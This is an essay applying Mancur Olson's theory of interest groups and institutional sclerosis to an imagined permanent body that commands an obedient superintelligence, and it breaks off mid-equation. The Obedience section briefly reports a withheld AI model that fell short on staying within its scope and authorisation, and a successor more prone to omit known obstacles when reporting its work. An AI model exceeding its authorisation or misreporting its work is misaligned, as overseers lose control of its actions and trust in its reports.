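# Interest groups and institutional sclerosis in a permanent body that commands a superintelligence

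## The commanding body and the assumptions behind the question

Institutional sclerosis is the loss of a society's ability to decide and adapt as organised interest groups accumulate in it. The idea comes from the American economist Mancur Olson, who argued that long-stable societies collect groups that win privileges for their members and obstruct change, until a war or revolution removes the groups. Olson was writing about countries. The question here is whether a small group of people commanding an AI far more capable than any human would grow rigid in the same way, if the AI does what they order, nobody can challenge them, and the arrangement lasts for centuries.

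Nobody seems to have fully applied Olson's work to a permanent body that commands a superintelligence. The nearest writing on AI and power tends to ask who will end up in charge. The Oxford economist Carvalho (2025), for instance, complains in *The Political-Economic Risks of AI* that the debate fixes on whether humans will control AI and neglects who will control those humans. The complaint is fair, but it leaves open how well the people in charge would govern in their third century. Olson's work bears on that question, but he wrote about tariffs, trade unions and cartels. Any conclusion about the imagined rulers is therefore an inference, and it is only as good as their likeness to the groups he studied.

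### The imagined case

The members of a hypothetical fifteen-seat commanding body meet, argue and vote. Any order that gets eight votes goes to the superintelligence, which runs the farms, the hospitals, the police and the weapons. Many people and groups without a seat have a lot to gain or lose from these orders, including provincial officials, professions, churches and the families of former members.

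When members die or retire, the body can fill their seats by election, appointment or inheritance. Candidates for election need supporters, so any group that can deliver supporters can trade that support for influence. If the sitting members appoint newcomers, the newcomers owe them their seats, and a majority of eight who agree with one another can go on choosing people who agree with them. An inherited seat belongs to a family, which acquires interests of its own (its lands, its clients, its rank against the other fourteen) that outlast any one holder. All three methods let organised interests in, though at different points.

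### Obedience

The first assumption is that the superintelligence carries out whatever the body orders under the body's rules and has no aims of its own. This rules out the danger that dominates most discussion of advanced AI, that the system might act against the people in charge of it. It also means the system won't break a deadlock among the fifteen members, as an AI with its own view of good government might. It will keep executing its last order until eight members vote for a new one.

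The imagined case makes a large assumption in supposing that the superintelligence will obey. In November 2026, the computer scientist Stuart Russell asked AI developers how people could keep power forever over entities far more powerful than themselves, as quoted in Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’*. The imagined case takes that problem as solved. Present systems do not meet the assumption. OpenAI held back its GPT-6.1 Astra model in September 2026 because it fell short on staying within its scope and authorisation, according to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*. OpenAI has since released a successor, as Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports, but in the company's own evaluation, quoted in thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the new model was more likely than GPT-6 Astra to omit known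 obstacles when reporting its work.

### No rival

The second assumption is that the body has no rival, meaning no actor inside or outside its domain that could defeat, replace or outperform it. So there is no foreign state with its own superintelligence, no rebel province with a chance of winning, and no neighbouring country whose visible prosperity would embarrass the fifteen members into reform. They may still quarrel among themselves.

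Competition ordinarily does much to keep organisations effective. A firm that lets its departments divide the budget among themselves loses customers to one that does not, and a kingdom that lets its regiments become sinecures may lose a war. The commanding body can let both happen because it has no rival to lose to. The economist Robin Hanson has a related worry about world government.

### Continuity

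The third assumption is that the body lasts for centuries without a break. Its members change, but its rules, records and standing orders carry over, and nobody ever redesigns the system from scratch. If each member serves twenty years, a fifteen-seat body makes 225 appointments in three hundred years. Each appointment is a chance to strike a bargain, and a bargain written into a standing order stays in force after the people who made it are gone.

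Continuity does not follow from the other two assumptions. An unrivalled body with an obedient AI might still dissolve itself or fall into civil war among its members. The case rules this out because the question is about the effects of long stability.

### Rent, and the trouble of organising to get it

A group under such a body would usually want what economists call rent, which is income or advantage that comes from a privilege and not from producing anything. Suppose a city allows only two hundred ferries on its river. A ferryman who would earn 30 a day in open trade earns 50, because the limit keeps other boats off the water. The extra 20 is rent. Rent-seeking is the effort people put into winning or keeping such a privilege. For example, the ferrymen might give dinners for the harbour council in the week it reviews the limit, which takes effort but transports no extra passengers.

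A superintelligence might make ferries and much else nearly free, but it could not create more seats on the commanding body, more coastline, or more first places in a queue. Rent would presumably come from scarce things like these, and from any rule that reserves a certain job for certain people.

But wanting a privilege is not enough to get one. *The Logic of Collective Action* (Olson 1965) argued that people with a common interest won't necessarily act together to advance it, and that expecting them to do so is inconsistent with assuming they are rational and self-interested. Until then, many social scientists had taken it for granted that a group would advance its common interest much as a single person advances his own.

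His example is an industry with many small producers who would all profit from a tariff. To get it they need a lobby, which takes money and time for publicity experts, organisers and letters to congressmen. But the tariff raises the price every producer receives, including those who gave nothing. One producer's contribution makes no noticeable difference to the outcome, so each producer sensibly keeps his money and hopes that the others pay. This is the free-rider problem, and it holds even when every producer is convinced that the tariff would be good for him.

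According to Olson, a producer in a large group has no reason to fear that the others will stop paying dues if he does. His leaving wouldn't noticeably add to anyone's burden, just as one small firm among thousands can raise its output without noticeably changing the price or other firms' plans. Olson doesn't think loyalty would keep members paying either. Modern states can appeal to patriotism, a shared language and often a shared religion, yet no major state has managed to live on voluntary contributions instead of taxes.

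Large groups that do organise therefore need a selective incentive, a benefit besides the common goal that only contributors receive. A growers' association might sell cheap crop insurance only to paid-up members, so that farmers join for the insurance and their dues also fund the lobbying. The incentive can also be a penalty for not contributing. Olson concludes that most trade unions could not survive without some form of compulsory membership.

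### Why fifteen people are not like fifteen thousand

Small groups are different, and since the commanding body is itself a small group, the reason is worth having exactly. Call the value of some shared benefit to the whole group *V*, the total cost of getting it *C*, and the fraction of the benefit that goes to one particular member *F*. If that member pays for the whole thing himself, he gains *F* × *V* and spends *C*. In Olson's analysis the group will presumably get the benefit when at least one member comes out ahead on those terms, that is, when

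*F* > *C* / *V*.

Here is an example with invented numbers. The fifteen members would all like a rule that lets each of them name his own successor. The rule is worth 10 units to each member, or 150 in total, and getting it passed takes 8 units of time and favours. Any member would therefore gain even if he did all the work alone. Suppose the rule does 1,500 units of harm to fifteen thousand people outside the body, so that each of them loses a tenth of a unit. If stopping the rule also takes 8 units, none of them has a reason to try, and the rule passes although it does ten times as much harm as good.

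Even a small group tends to get less of a shared benefit than would be best for it, because each member stops contributing when his own share of the next gain no longer covers what he would have to put in. A member who gets a fifteenth of the benefit stops when one more unit spent would still bring the group fifteen. Inequality reduces this shortfall, because a member with a much bigger stake than the others keeps contributing for longer. The others then benefit without contributing, which Olson calls a tendency for the great to suffer "exploitation" by the small.

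His simple model also assumes that each member acts alone, without bargaining. He argues in a note that bargaining would usually lead to much the same results, since a large member who threatens to give less hurts himself most. That may not hold for fifteen people who meet every week for twenty years, because they can watch one another, trade votes and punish a shirker, which should make joint action easier than the formula implies. David Hume made this point in a passage that Olson cites. Two neighbours can agree to drain a meadow they share, because each knows that the project will fail if he doesn't do his part, but a thousand people could hardly agree on it at all.

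The fifteen will not necessarily act in the interest of all fifteen, because a group of five inside the body is smaller still and can organise more easily. Olson allows that factions within an organisation have common interests of their own, and often one of these is to defeat another faction. Below the commanding body, a dozen provincial governors can likewise organise more easily than the inhabitants of their provinces. If the reasoning carries over, the groups that first get a hearing from the body will be small ones with a lot to gain.

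### Four ways for such a body to fail

A permanent ruling body could go wrong in several ways, and people often run them together under words like "stagnation" or "tyranny".

Sclerosis is the failure that occurs when many groups can each block change. Suppose that over two centuries the physicians have won a rule that a licensed human must approve every treatment, the governors have won fixed shares of all building material, and the old families have won a third of the coast. Each group has friends on the body. The members ask the superintelligence for a better plan, and it gives them one that would make the population much healthier and richer but would end each group's privilege. Each group's friends block the whole plan until the part that hurts their group is removed. Nothing of substance passes, and the superintelligence keeps carrying out the old orders perfectly. This can happen even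 if no group is especially obstinate. If fifteen parties each have a veto, each would accept a given reform nine times in ten, and their objections are unrelated, the reform passes about one time in five.

Seizure by one faction is nearly the opposite of sclerosis. Eight members make a pact, vote to expel the other seven, and order the superintelligence to take instructions from them alone. The body can then decide very fast, but the problem is that it serves only the faction.

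The body can lose competence even when its members agree and nobody blocks a decision. Carvalho suggests that people who compete with AI systems may invest less in learning new skills and have fewer skilled people to learn from, until human ability declines. He is writing about workers, but the same might happen to rulers. After ten generations of asking the AI for a recommendation and approving it, the fifteen may no longer be able to frame the question or tell a good plan from a bad one, and may not understand what they are approving.

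In deliberate lock-in, an institution stays fixed because its founders intended it to. They write a charter and order the superintelligence to refuse any later instruction that would amend it, and three hundred years later it still refuses. The living members may be capable, united and eager for reform, but the AI still follows the founders' order. The paper *AGI and Lock-in* examines how long AI could keep institutions fixed.

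In practice these problems would mix. A charter could freeze a guild's privilege in place, and an ignorant member is surely easier to lobby than a well-informed one. But their remedies and evidence differ. Olson's theory concerns sclerosis, which is the only one discussed from here on. In sclerosis, the members can see a better course, no founder has forbidden it, and no single faction rules, yet the members still cannot take it.

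The remaining questions are whether distributional coalitions would form inside or underneath such a body, and whether anything could remove them if they did. Olson later used this term for organised groups that seek a larger share for their members rather than a larger total.

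## Olson's argument that stable societies grow rigid

In *The Rise and Decline of Nations* (1982), Olson turned from the many groups that never organise to how the few that do affect a country over a long peace. He argued, roughly, that an organised group usually gains more by taking a larger share of the national income than by helping that income grow. Such groups are hard to start but seldom disappear, so a country that escapes war and revolution collects more of them with each generation. They make decisions slowly and defend the arrangements they benefit from, so as they multiply, the country gets worse at adapting to change.

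### The arithmetic of a small share

Olson illustrates the first step with numbers in *How Bright are the Northern Lights?* (1990), a short book about the Swedish economy. He imagines an organisation, such as a trade union or an association of firms, whose members earn 1 per cent of a country's income. If it lobbies for a policy that makes the whole country richer, its members pay the full cost of the lobbying but receive, on average, 1 per cent of the gain. They benefit overall only if the country gains more than a hundred times what they spend.

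Now suppose the organisation seeks a transfer of 5 units to its own members. They receive all 5. The transfer will usually shrink the national income as well, and economists leave the 5 units themselves out of that loss, because the recipients belong to the country too. If the loss is *L*, the members bear 1 per cent of it, and their net gain is

5 − 0.01 × *L*.

The members' net gain stays above zero until *L* reaches 500. At a loss of 400, they are still 1 unit ahead, while everyone else is 401 units worse off. If they instead spend 5 units lobbying for a policy that makes the country 400 units richer, they get back only 4 and end up 1 unit behind. A group that considers only its members' income will therefore lobby for the harmful policy and ignore the beneficial one.

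This can happen even if the members aren't unusually selfish, because their officers would serve them badly by doing anything else. Olson compares such societies to china shops full of wrestlers who fight over the china and break far more of it than they carry off.

The group would tolerate at most 500 in damage for a transfer of 5, and most transfers presumably do much less. The limit falls as the group's share of the country's income rises. A group with a tenth of that income would stop at 50, which is why Olson treats very large, "encompassing" organisations as a separate case.

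### Organising takes time and luck

Free riding prevents every trade and district from organising at once, even though taking from others is so profitable. Organising takes time because a large group must find a selective incentive to hold its members, and a small group must bargain until everyone agrees.

Olson illustrates the role of luck with a story about Jimmy Hoffa, later a powerful American union leader, who worked in a Michigan warehouse as a young man. One hot June day the warehouse received a large load of strawberries and other fresh produce that would be worthless if it didn't reach customers quickly. Hoffa and his friends chose that moment to strike and form a union, and the managers gave in to save the produce. Without such a shipment, or someone bold enough to take advantage of it, workers with the same grievances might have waited years to organize.

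The groups that organise first tend to be small or already well placed. Adam Smith complained in 1776 about merchants and master manufacturers who colluded over prices, and noticed that townspeople could combine more easily than country people, who lived too far apart. According to Olson, the learned professions organised well before workers of lower income and status, and skilled workers before unskilled ones. He knew of no society in which the unemployed or the poorest had organised at all. This order fits his theory, but it would also fit a simpler explanation, that governments suppressed workers' associations for longer than they suppressed guilds. It is therefore weaker support than he made it seem.

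Olson concludes in *Collective Action* (2008), an entry in an economics dictionary, that because organising is difficult, only long-stable societies will have many interest groups. Where repression, revolution or total defeat has recently destroyed the old groups, few new ones have had time to form.

### How the number of groups grows

Olson's argument depends on organisations being hard to get rid of as well as slow to form. If old groups died as fast as new ones formed, their number would never rise, however long the peace.

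Olson's claim that interest groups tend to survive once formed is plausible, given what he says about selective incentives. A farmer who joined an association for its cheap insurance has no reason to leave when it wins a tariff, and the association then has the tariff to defend.

The number of interest groups in a stable country depends heavily on how often groups dissolve. Suppose two new groups form every decade. If none ever dissolves, the country has 20 groups after a century and 100 after five centuries. If an upheaval clears them all away every 80 years, the number never passes 16. If there is no upheaval but 5 per cent of existing groups dissolve each decade, the number levels off near 40, because 5 per cent of 40 is two, the same as the number of new groups.

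| Years since the start | No group dissolves | 5 per cent dissolve each decade | Upheaval every 80 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 20 | 16 | 4 |
| 200 | 40 | 26 | 8 |
| 300 | 60 | 31 | 12 |
| 500 | 100 | 37 | 4 |

In a country without upheavals, the number of groups cannot rise above the number formed per decade multiplied by the average life of a group in decades. At a loss of 5 per cent a decade, the average group lives for two hundred years, which is very long for an association. If groups lasted fifty years on average, the country would never have more than about ten of them. If no group ever died, slower formation would only delay the growth, but even a modest death rate limits it. The claim that a society becomes ever more rigid therefore depends mainly on how long its organisations survive, and much less on how hard they are to found.

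Neither rate has to stay constant. Econlib, an economics website, describes Olson's process as partly one of imitation. Steel producers win limits on imported steel, other industries notice, and soon one of them is lobbying for limits on imported tyres. Such imitation would speed up the formation of groups. But the groups that can organise most easily do so first, so formation may eventually slow as a country runs short of groups able to organise.

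A country could still be in serious trouble even if the number of interest groups has a ceiling. Suppose that each group can block any reform but lets 99 in 100 through, independently of the others. A reform then passes 85 per cent of the time with 16 groups, 67 per cent with 40, and 37 per cent with 100. Most real lobbies have far less than a full veto, but the example shows why the number of groups matters even when each one rarely blocks a reform.

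### The nine implications

Olson condensed his book into nine implications. In plain words, the list in Thingfinder's *Distributional coalitions slow down a society's capacity to adopt new technologies* (2014) comes to this:

1. No country will ever have all its common interests equally well organised, so none can reach the best outcome by having every group bargain with every other.
2. A stable society whose borders do not change tends to gather more cartels and lobbies as time passes.
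3. Small groups have more than their share of organising power. In a stable society this advantage shrinks but never quite goes away.
4. On the whole, special-interest groups lower efficiency and total income and make politics more divisive.
5. Encompassing organisations have some reason to care about the prosperity of the whole society and to keep the cost of their own transfers down.
6. Distributional coalitions decide more slowly than their individual members would, have crowded agendas, and fix prices more often than quantities.
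7. They delay new technology and keep resources from moving to better uses, which slows economic growth.
8. A coalition that has grown large enough to succeed keeps newcomers out and tries to keep its members alike in income and values.
9. As coalitions accumulate, regulation and informal understandings become more complicated, government does more, and society evolves in a different direction.

Olson's second implication, as Marginal Revolution's *The Rise and Decline and Rise Again of Mancur Olson* (2021) puts it, is that the longer a country is stable, the more distributional coalitions it will have. The argument assumes unchanged borders because a country that joins a larger market exposes its cartels to new competitors.

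Economists have disputed Olson's third claim, that small groups have an advantage in collective action. Esteban and Ray, in *Collective Action and the Group Size Paradox*, modelled groups that lobby against one another and found that larger groups do better if the cost of lobbying rises at least as steeply as the square of the effort. When the cost equals the square, one person who supplies ten units of effort bears a cost of 100, whereas ten people who supply one unit each bear a total cost of 10. When costs rise less steeply, the larger group can still win if enough of the prize is a public benefit, which each member can enjoy without leaving less for the others. The result matters less for people who have no lobby at all, such as the unemployed.

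#### How coalitions waste income

The fourth implication is that coalitions make society as a whole poorer, as well as taking some of its wealth for themselves. Olson traces most of this waste to the conditions attached to a privilege. In his example, the owners and workers of unprofitable shipyards successfully lobby for a ban on buying foreign ships. They benefit only while they stay in shipbuilding, so they stay, and the country loses what they would have produced in a better trade. A payment they could keep even if they changed trades would cost the country little beyond the tax needed to fund it.

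A thriving industry can waste resources too. If a tariff raises its prices, capital and workers move in from elsewhere until the last to arrive produce less of value than they did where they came from.

Olson says that many studies have found transfers that cost society several times what the recipients gained. He concedes that economists may have picked those cases because the waste was so large. The typical cost of a coalition is therefore uncertain, even if coalitions clearly impose a net cost.

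#### Slow decisions and crowded agendas

Olson's sixth implication is that coalitions decide more slowly than their members would alone, because the members must bargain before the coalition can act, and they have many questions to get through. A ferryman who owns one boat can change his fare immediately. If two hundred ferrymen set the fare together, they have to call a meeting, hear from those with old boats and those with new ones, and find terms that nearly all of them will accept. The meeting must also deal with the harbour council, the fuel supplier and the member who has been giving secret discounts.

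Members will also look for ways around their own agreements. Olson notes that a firm in a price-fixing agreement can win customers with better quality or free extras while charging the official price. To last, the agreement therefore has to define the product as well as the price. Coalitions probably prefer fixing prices to limiting quantities because the same price can apply to every member. A limit on quantity requires them to decide which members must sell less, and each member will argue that it should be someone else.

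#### New technology

Olson explains the seventh implication through a hypothetical government that grants an industry a high price and wants only the existing firms to benefit. Officials must then stop those firms from expanding to take advantage of the high price. They have to watch each firm's output and decide whether a given expense is a repair or a new investment. A new technique usually changes how much a firm ought to invest and produce, so the firm needs permission to use it. Its rivals, who would lose by the change, can use the same procedure to stop it.

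In this account, the officials delay the new technique as a side effect of preventing abuse of a subsidy, not because anyone is hostile to invention as such.

Olson thinks slower innovation usually causes a much larger loss than using today's resources badly. This could be true because growth compounds. A hypothetical country that wastes 5 per cent of its income every year is always 5 per cent poorer than it would have been. If the country instead grows by 1.5 per cent a year rather than 2, it is hardly worse off at first, but after a century it is 39 per cent poorer.

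The same could happen under the commanding body, although the superintelligence would do the inventing. If the provincial governors hold fixed shares of all building material, and the superintelligence designs a material that replaces most of it, the body must decide what those shares now entitle the governors to. Until it does, it may prefer to leave the new material unused.

#### Closed membership and complicated rules

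Once a coalition has won a fixed prize, its members lose by admitting anyone else. Two hundred licensed ferrymen who each collect a rent of 20 a day receive 4,000 in total. If fifty more licences were issued, each ferryman would get 16, or less if the extra boats lowered fares. A coalition wants recruits while it is too weak to win anything, but it stops admitting them once it can win, because newcomers would then only take a share of the proceeds.

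Bargaining probably also helps explain why interest groups prefer members with similar incomes and values. Two hundred ferrymen with similar boats and habits can agree on a fare sooner than a more varied group of the same size.

The privileges themselves lead to complicated rules. A limit on ferries needs a definition of a ferry, and the definition needs amending when somebody starts a service of large rowing boats. Olson's remark about social evolution is vaguer, but he seems to have meant that such a society comes to reward people more for skill at bargaining over shares and less for skill at producing things.

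### Becker's objection

Becker (1983) took a more optimistic view in *A Theory of Competition Among Pressure Groups for Political Influence*, arguing that the people who lose from a policy push back, and push harder the more wasteful it is. In his model, those who receive a subsidy and those who pay for it through taxes both exert political pressure. The outcome depends on the size of each group, how efficiently it produces pressure, how much influence that pressure brings, and how large the deadweight cost is, meaning the part of the loss that nobody receives.

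Suppose a transfer gives its recipients 5 and has a deadweight cost of 1. The payers lose 6, so both sides have about equally strong reasons to fight. If the deadweight cost is 20, the payers lose 25 and would spend up to that much to stop a policy worth only 5 to the recipients. Waste therefore gives the recipients less reason to lobby and the payers more reason to resist. On this view, the transfer that costs society 400 to deliver 5 should hardly ever survive, since nearly everyone has a reason to oppose it and even the recipients would prefer a cheaper form of it.

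Olson cites the political economist Donald Wittman, who argued that only the cost of bargaining keeps a society from reaching its most efficient state. In this view, if both sides can gain from ending a wasteful policy, they should keep negotiating until they end it.

Olson accepts that waste would be a political handicap if everything else were equal. But the people who lose from a privilege are mostly unorganised, so they don't compete. If the loss of 401 in the earlier example falls on a million people, each loses about 0.0004, and most will never hear of it.

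Citizens can reasonably remain ignorant of public policy. A citizen who studies it does all the work himself, but in a country of a million people he gets only about a millionth of the benefit from any improvement that results. His vote is also very unlikely to decide anything. Olson calls this rational ignorance, and he cites surveys in which about half of American voters did not know their congressman's name.

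Organised groups take advantage of this by seeking privileges that do not look like transfers. Physicians ask the state to keep out "unqualified" practitioners, which sounds like a service to patients. Manufacturers ask for a tariff and say it will strengthen the nation. Olson observes that protected industries almost always refuse to exchange their protection for open payments from the treasury, because they expect to lose a privilege that voters can see. The check Becker describes depends on people noticing what they lose, so it is weakest on the hidden and often more expensive transfers that these groups prefer.

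Acemoglu and Robinson (2001), in *Inefficient Redistribution*, offer a different reply that doesn't depend on ignorance. They suggest that when a group's influence depends on its size, and no government can bind its successors to go on paying, the group may prefer a less efficient subsidy because it keeps up the group's numbers and so protects its power. A farmer who receives unconditional cash may sell up and move to town, leaving one fewer farmer to vote for the next subsidy. A high guaranteed price for grain keeps him on the land and attracts others to it.

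Becker's objection still has some force. A tariff on steel hurts car makers, who are few, rich and well organised, and who will notice it. Olson himself accepts that when there are organised interests on both sides, the opponents of a privilege can afford to publicise their case against it. The student notes archived as Wikisum's *A theory of competition among pressure groups for political influence* highlight the central point of Becker's model, that a group full of free riders can still win if its opponents have a worse free-rider problem. So the two theories disagree mainly about how often the losers have an effective organisation of their own, and if Olson's first implication is right, some of them never will.

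Rent-seeking seems to cost less than theory suggests, which is awkward for Olson's argument. According to *Where are the Rent Seekers?*, the economist Gordon Tullock made this point and explained it by free riding inside interest groups and politicians' accountability to voters. The free riding might persist under the commanding body, but most people under it have no way to vote anyone out.

### Among fifteen people

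Some of Olson's premises, such as the 1 per cent share, depend on a large society. A group with that share would want a transfer of 5 until its total cost reached 500, but a member who receives a fifteenth of the total income would stop wanting it at 75. He might, however, owe his seat to a profession or a province with a much smaller share, and then he may vote according to that share instead of his own.

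The slow organising Olson describes also depends on large numbers of people. His *Dictatorship, Democracy, and Development* points to bands of fifty to a hundred people who cooperate by voluntary agreement, and a chamber of fifteen should find that easier still. Eight members could form a majority coalition in one evening. The chamber is also too small to hold a hundred separate organisations, so the long build-up of groups would have to take place among the people below it.

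A member has much less excuse for ignorance than an ordinary citizen. He has one vote in fifteen, and he can ask the superintelligence what any privilege costs and who pays for it. Olson's main reply to Becker is therefore much weaker inside the body, where wasteful bargains ought to meet better-informed resistance than in any country Olson studied. The reply is stronger for everyone else, because a weaver in a distant province may not be allowed to ask the superintelligence the same question, and she has no vote to use if she learns the answer.

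Persistence, on the other hand, doesn't seem to require a large group. Baron and Bowen (2013), in *Dynamic Coalitions*, modelled legislators who can change a policy in any period but whose last decision stays in force if they pass nothing new. They found stable arrangements in which coalition members strictly prefer keeping the coalition to dissolving it and bargaining again, and some of these arrangements keep inefficient policies in place. The model shows that such coalitions are possible, but not that they are likely. Still, the commanding body also keeps its last decision in force until it passes a new one, and the coalitions in the model hold together without dues or insurance schemes.

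A body of fifteen could also exclude newcomers, since a sixteenth seat would dilute each member's power. It could decide slowly too, because fifteen people form 105 pairs and a favour to one member may break a promise to another. The superintelligence can draft a compromise in a second, but the members still have to accept it.

Complicated rules might spread even more easily than in Olson's countries. A government has some reason to simplify when its human officials lose track of ten thousand exceptions, but a superintelligence could apply all of them without a mistake.

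Olson counted organisations because, in the societies he studied, a privilege needed somebody to keep defending it. Under a body that commands a superintelligence, it may make more sense to count standing orders, which can stay in force without a group's members or dues to support them. If the body grants two privileges a decade and repeals none, it will have a hundred after five centuries, even if every group that asked for one has broken up.

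## What the tests of Olson's theory found

Olson first tested his theory on the American states, where differences in national policy can't explain why one state grows faster than another. In *Why both the right and the left have failed*, an article in the magazine Resources, he pointed out that the industrial Northeast and Midwest had declined while the South and West grew, although all four regions had the same presidents and economic policies.

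### The age of a state

Olson needed to measure how long each state had been stable. According to Heckelman's *Explaining the rain*, a 2007 review of the research on Olson's book, Olson usually counted the years since statehood. For the former Confederate states he counted from the end of the Civil War, on the view that Reconstruction had rebuilt their institutions. New York and Georgia both joined the Union in 1788, but by this method New York had been stable for 177 years in 1965 and Georgia for only 100.

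Olson found that older US states had a larger share of their workers in trade unions, and that states with more union members grew more slowly. *The Causal Effect of Regulations on Economic Growth* (McLaughlin and Wong, 2024) reports that older states also grew more slowly, in total income and in income per person, from 1946 to 1978 and from 1965 to 1978. McLaughlin and Wong find this noteworthy because most of the states had joined the Union at least a century before those years.

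The union figures matter because they test an actual interest group as the link between a state's age and its growth. But they leave out physicians, farmers and manufacturers, and they may not reflect age at all. Many southern and western states had laws against making union membership a condition of a job, and Olson himself thought that most unions could not survive without some compulsion. Those laws would have kept unions small in many of the states he counted as young, no matter how much time workers there had to organise.

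The older states also had older industries, as Rosser notes in *The rise and decline of Mancur Olson's view*. A state full of ageing steelworks would probably have strong unions and slow growth even if lobbying had no effect on either. Rosser describes the link between a state's age and slow growth as strong once Olson excluded the Confederate states. To fit the South into the theory, Olson had to add other factors, such as transport and the region's social peculiarities.

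Other economists repeated the exercise and got conflicting results. McLaughlin and Wong cite Richard Vedder and Lowell Gallaway, who found that income per person grew more slowly in older and more unionised states. They also cite Mark Crain and Katherine Lee, who found slower growth where business associations took in more revenue relative to the state's income. Crain and Lee's finding helps Olson's case because it doesn't depend on unions.

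Oates and Wallis, in *Does Economic Sclerosis Set in With Age?*, used data for the whole twentieth century and found no convincing evidence that older states grew more slowly. Younger states typically had relatively large governments, although Olson's theory might suggest small ones. The only version of their test that favoured Olson treated all population movements as results of the forces he described. When someone retires from Ohio to Arizona for the sunshine, Arizona's income rises and Ohio's falls, and that version attributes Ohio's loss to its lobbies.

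In *Interest Group Politics and Economic Growth in the U.S. States*, Gray and Lowery (1988) argued that Olson's state tests paid too little attention to how groups affect growth, and that a static comparison obscures cause and effect. When they measured the groups more thoroughly, they found influences quite different from those Olson expected. In an exchange that Brace, Cohen and colleagues published as *How much do interest groups influence state economic growth?*, two critics then argued that Gray and Lowery's model misspecified the causes of state growth. The American evidence therefore depends a good deal on which model of growth one accepts.

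### More than fifty studies

In 2007 Heckelman reviewed more than 50 works, some statistical tests and others narrative studies of particular countries. He concluded that the theory was "generally but certainly not universally supported", and that the two kinds of study supported it about equally. According to McLaughlin and Wong's account of his review, 57 per cent of the 28 statistical studies supported the theory, 18 per cent had mixed results and 25 per cent gave no support.

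Sixteen to seven is a respectable record, but the 28 tests were hardly independent. Many of them followed Olson's own method, and most tests of the theory compare either American states or countries. Something unusual about the postwar decades could have produced the pattern in many of these studies at once. McLaughlin and Wong also caution that all 28 show only correlations. Heckelman looked for bias by method, place of publication and author location, and found none, but his check could not detect studies that went unpublished because they found nothing.

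A bigger problem is that, according to Heckelman, only a handful of studies directly tested whether stable societies accumulate groups, although the rest of the theory depends on it. Most studies instead examined the claims that coalitions reduce income and slow growth, or related stability directly to growth without including the groups.

Researchers use years of stability as a stand-in for coalitions, probably for practical reasons. The date of a constitution or an invasion is easy to look up, but no country has a complete register of its lobbies, cartels and informal understandings over the past century. Even with such a register, a simple count would give a birdwatching society the same weight as the steel industry. Stability is an imperfect stand-in because a long-stable country may also have an older population, older factories and less left to learn from abroad, any of which could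 slow its growth.

Stability is also an awkward stand-in because, as Heckelman points out, Olson did not expect constant turmoil to help, since it opens new ways to seek rents. In Olson's theory, the country with the best prospects has had a recent upheaval and can now expect a long calm. A study that ranks countries from most to least turbulent would put that country in the middle and could miss the effect entirely.

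### Whether groups accumulate

The few direct tests disagree about stability. Murrell (1984), in *An examination of the factors affecting the formation of interest groups*, studied members of the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich democracies. Three factors had support in all his tests: population, decentralised government and the time since a country began to modernise. The last differs from the period of stability in Olson's theory, though the two sound similar. Germany, for example, is old by Murrell's measure because it industrialised in the nineteenth century, but young by Olson's because it suffered total defeat in 1945.

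Bischoff (2003), in *Determinants of the increase in the number of interest groups*, tested political stability and economic development as rival explanations in 21 OECD countries. He found that development had a significant positive effect on the number of groups and stability had no significant effect. A sample of 21 is small enough to miss a moderate effect, though it was large enough to detect the effect of development. Wilson, Coates and Heckelman (2007), in *Determinants of Interest Group Formation*, used panel data, which cover the same countries at several dates. They found that stability did appear to contribute, along with development, the political system, size and diversity.

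I read these three as suggesting that stability probably helps groups to form, and that wealth may matter more. That would change the timetable for the imagined case. If groups form as people grow richer, perhaps because each new line of work acquires its own association, people whom a superintelligence has made rich might organise within a generation or two. However, the OECD results come mainly from countries where people can form associations freely, and the commanding body could forbid associations.

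Coalitions may also make an economy steadier. Heckelman and Wilson (2014), in *Interest Groups and the “Rise and Decline” of Growth*, take it as known that interest groups lower average growth, and ask whether they also make growth more erratic. Across countries, they found that more groups go with more stable growth. If that is right, sclerosis need not look like a crisis to a ruler, who might see only a long run of calm and rather mediocre years.

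### Catch-up growth

The main rival explanation for Olson's growth results is catch-up. A poor region can copy techniques that a rich one had to invent, and its low wages attract capital, so it tends to grow faster until the gap narrows.

An older state can grow more slowly than a younger one even if neither has any lobbies, because the younger state may be poorer and catching up. Suppose the old state has an average income of 100 and grows by 2 per cent a year, while the young state has an average income of 60 and grows by 3 per cent because it is copying the first. The young state needs about fifty years to catch up, and an economist who compares the two at any time in those years will find that the older state grows more slowly.

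Yu, Wallace and Nardinelli (1991) compared catch-up by poorer states with state fiscal policy, and found that catch-up was the most powerful explanation of why growth rates differed between American states. They also saw signs that catch-up had been slowing since 1975. Olson's data end in 1978, so they come almost entirely from the years when catch-up was strong.

This doesn't refute Olson, since a region can be catching up and also have few coalitions. Separating the two explanations requires comparing states that started with similar incomes but differ in age, which a plain correlation between age and growth doesn't do.

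Olson used Germany and Japan as leading examples. He argued that defeat had destroyed the narrow interest groups that held them back, and both countries grew very fast in the 1950s and 1960s. But by 1945 both had fallen far behind the United States, and they had skilled workers and a great deal to rebuild, so catch-up growth also predicts the boom.

Growth in both countries was much slower after 1980. Olson's theory can explain this by the time new coalitions had had to form, and the catch-up theory by how little was left to copy. The timing seems to me to favour catch-up. If coalitions could return within about forty years, the American states should have differed little by age in Olson's data, because most of them were already more than a century old. If coalitions need much longer, they formed too late to explain the slowdown in Germany and Japan. A defender of Olson could reply that Germans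 and Japanese already knew how to run unions and trade associations and so rebuilt them quickly.

Long-run growth rates are also hard for Olson's theory to explain. The sociologist Kenworthy observes in *Economic growth* that many rich, long-standing democracies have grown at a remarkably constant rate for a century or more, and that a country often returns to its old rate after an unusually good or bad decade. If coalitions had been accumulating and slowing growth all that time, the rate should have fallen. Perhaps faster invention offset their growing effect, but the two would have had to stay nearly in balance for a hundred years.

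### Counting rules

McLaughlin and Wong count rules, which avoids the problem of counting groups. They work at the Mercatus Center, a free-market research centre at George Mason University, and their study is a working paper with provisional results. They counted every "shall", "must", "may not", "required" and "prohibited" in each state's statutes and regulations. The average was about 276,000 restrictions, and the highest was about 890,000. These rules are more like the standing orders that could pile up under a commanding body than lobbies are.

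A direct comparison of restrictions with growth could mislead, because a state in trouble may cut its rules and so make light regulation look harmful. McLaughlin and Wong therefore work in two steps. They first predict a state's restrictions *R* from its age *A* in years, and then relate its annual growth *g* to the predicted figure. Leaving out their controls for the state's population and area around the time it joined the Union, the two equations are

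ln *R* = *a* + 0.0038 × *A*

*g* = *b* − 0.037 × (predicted ln *R*).

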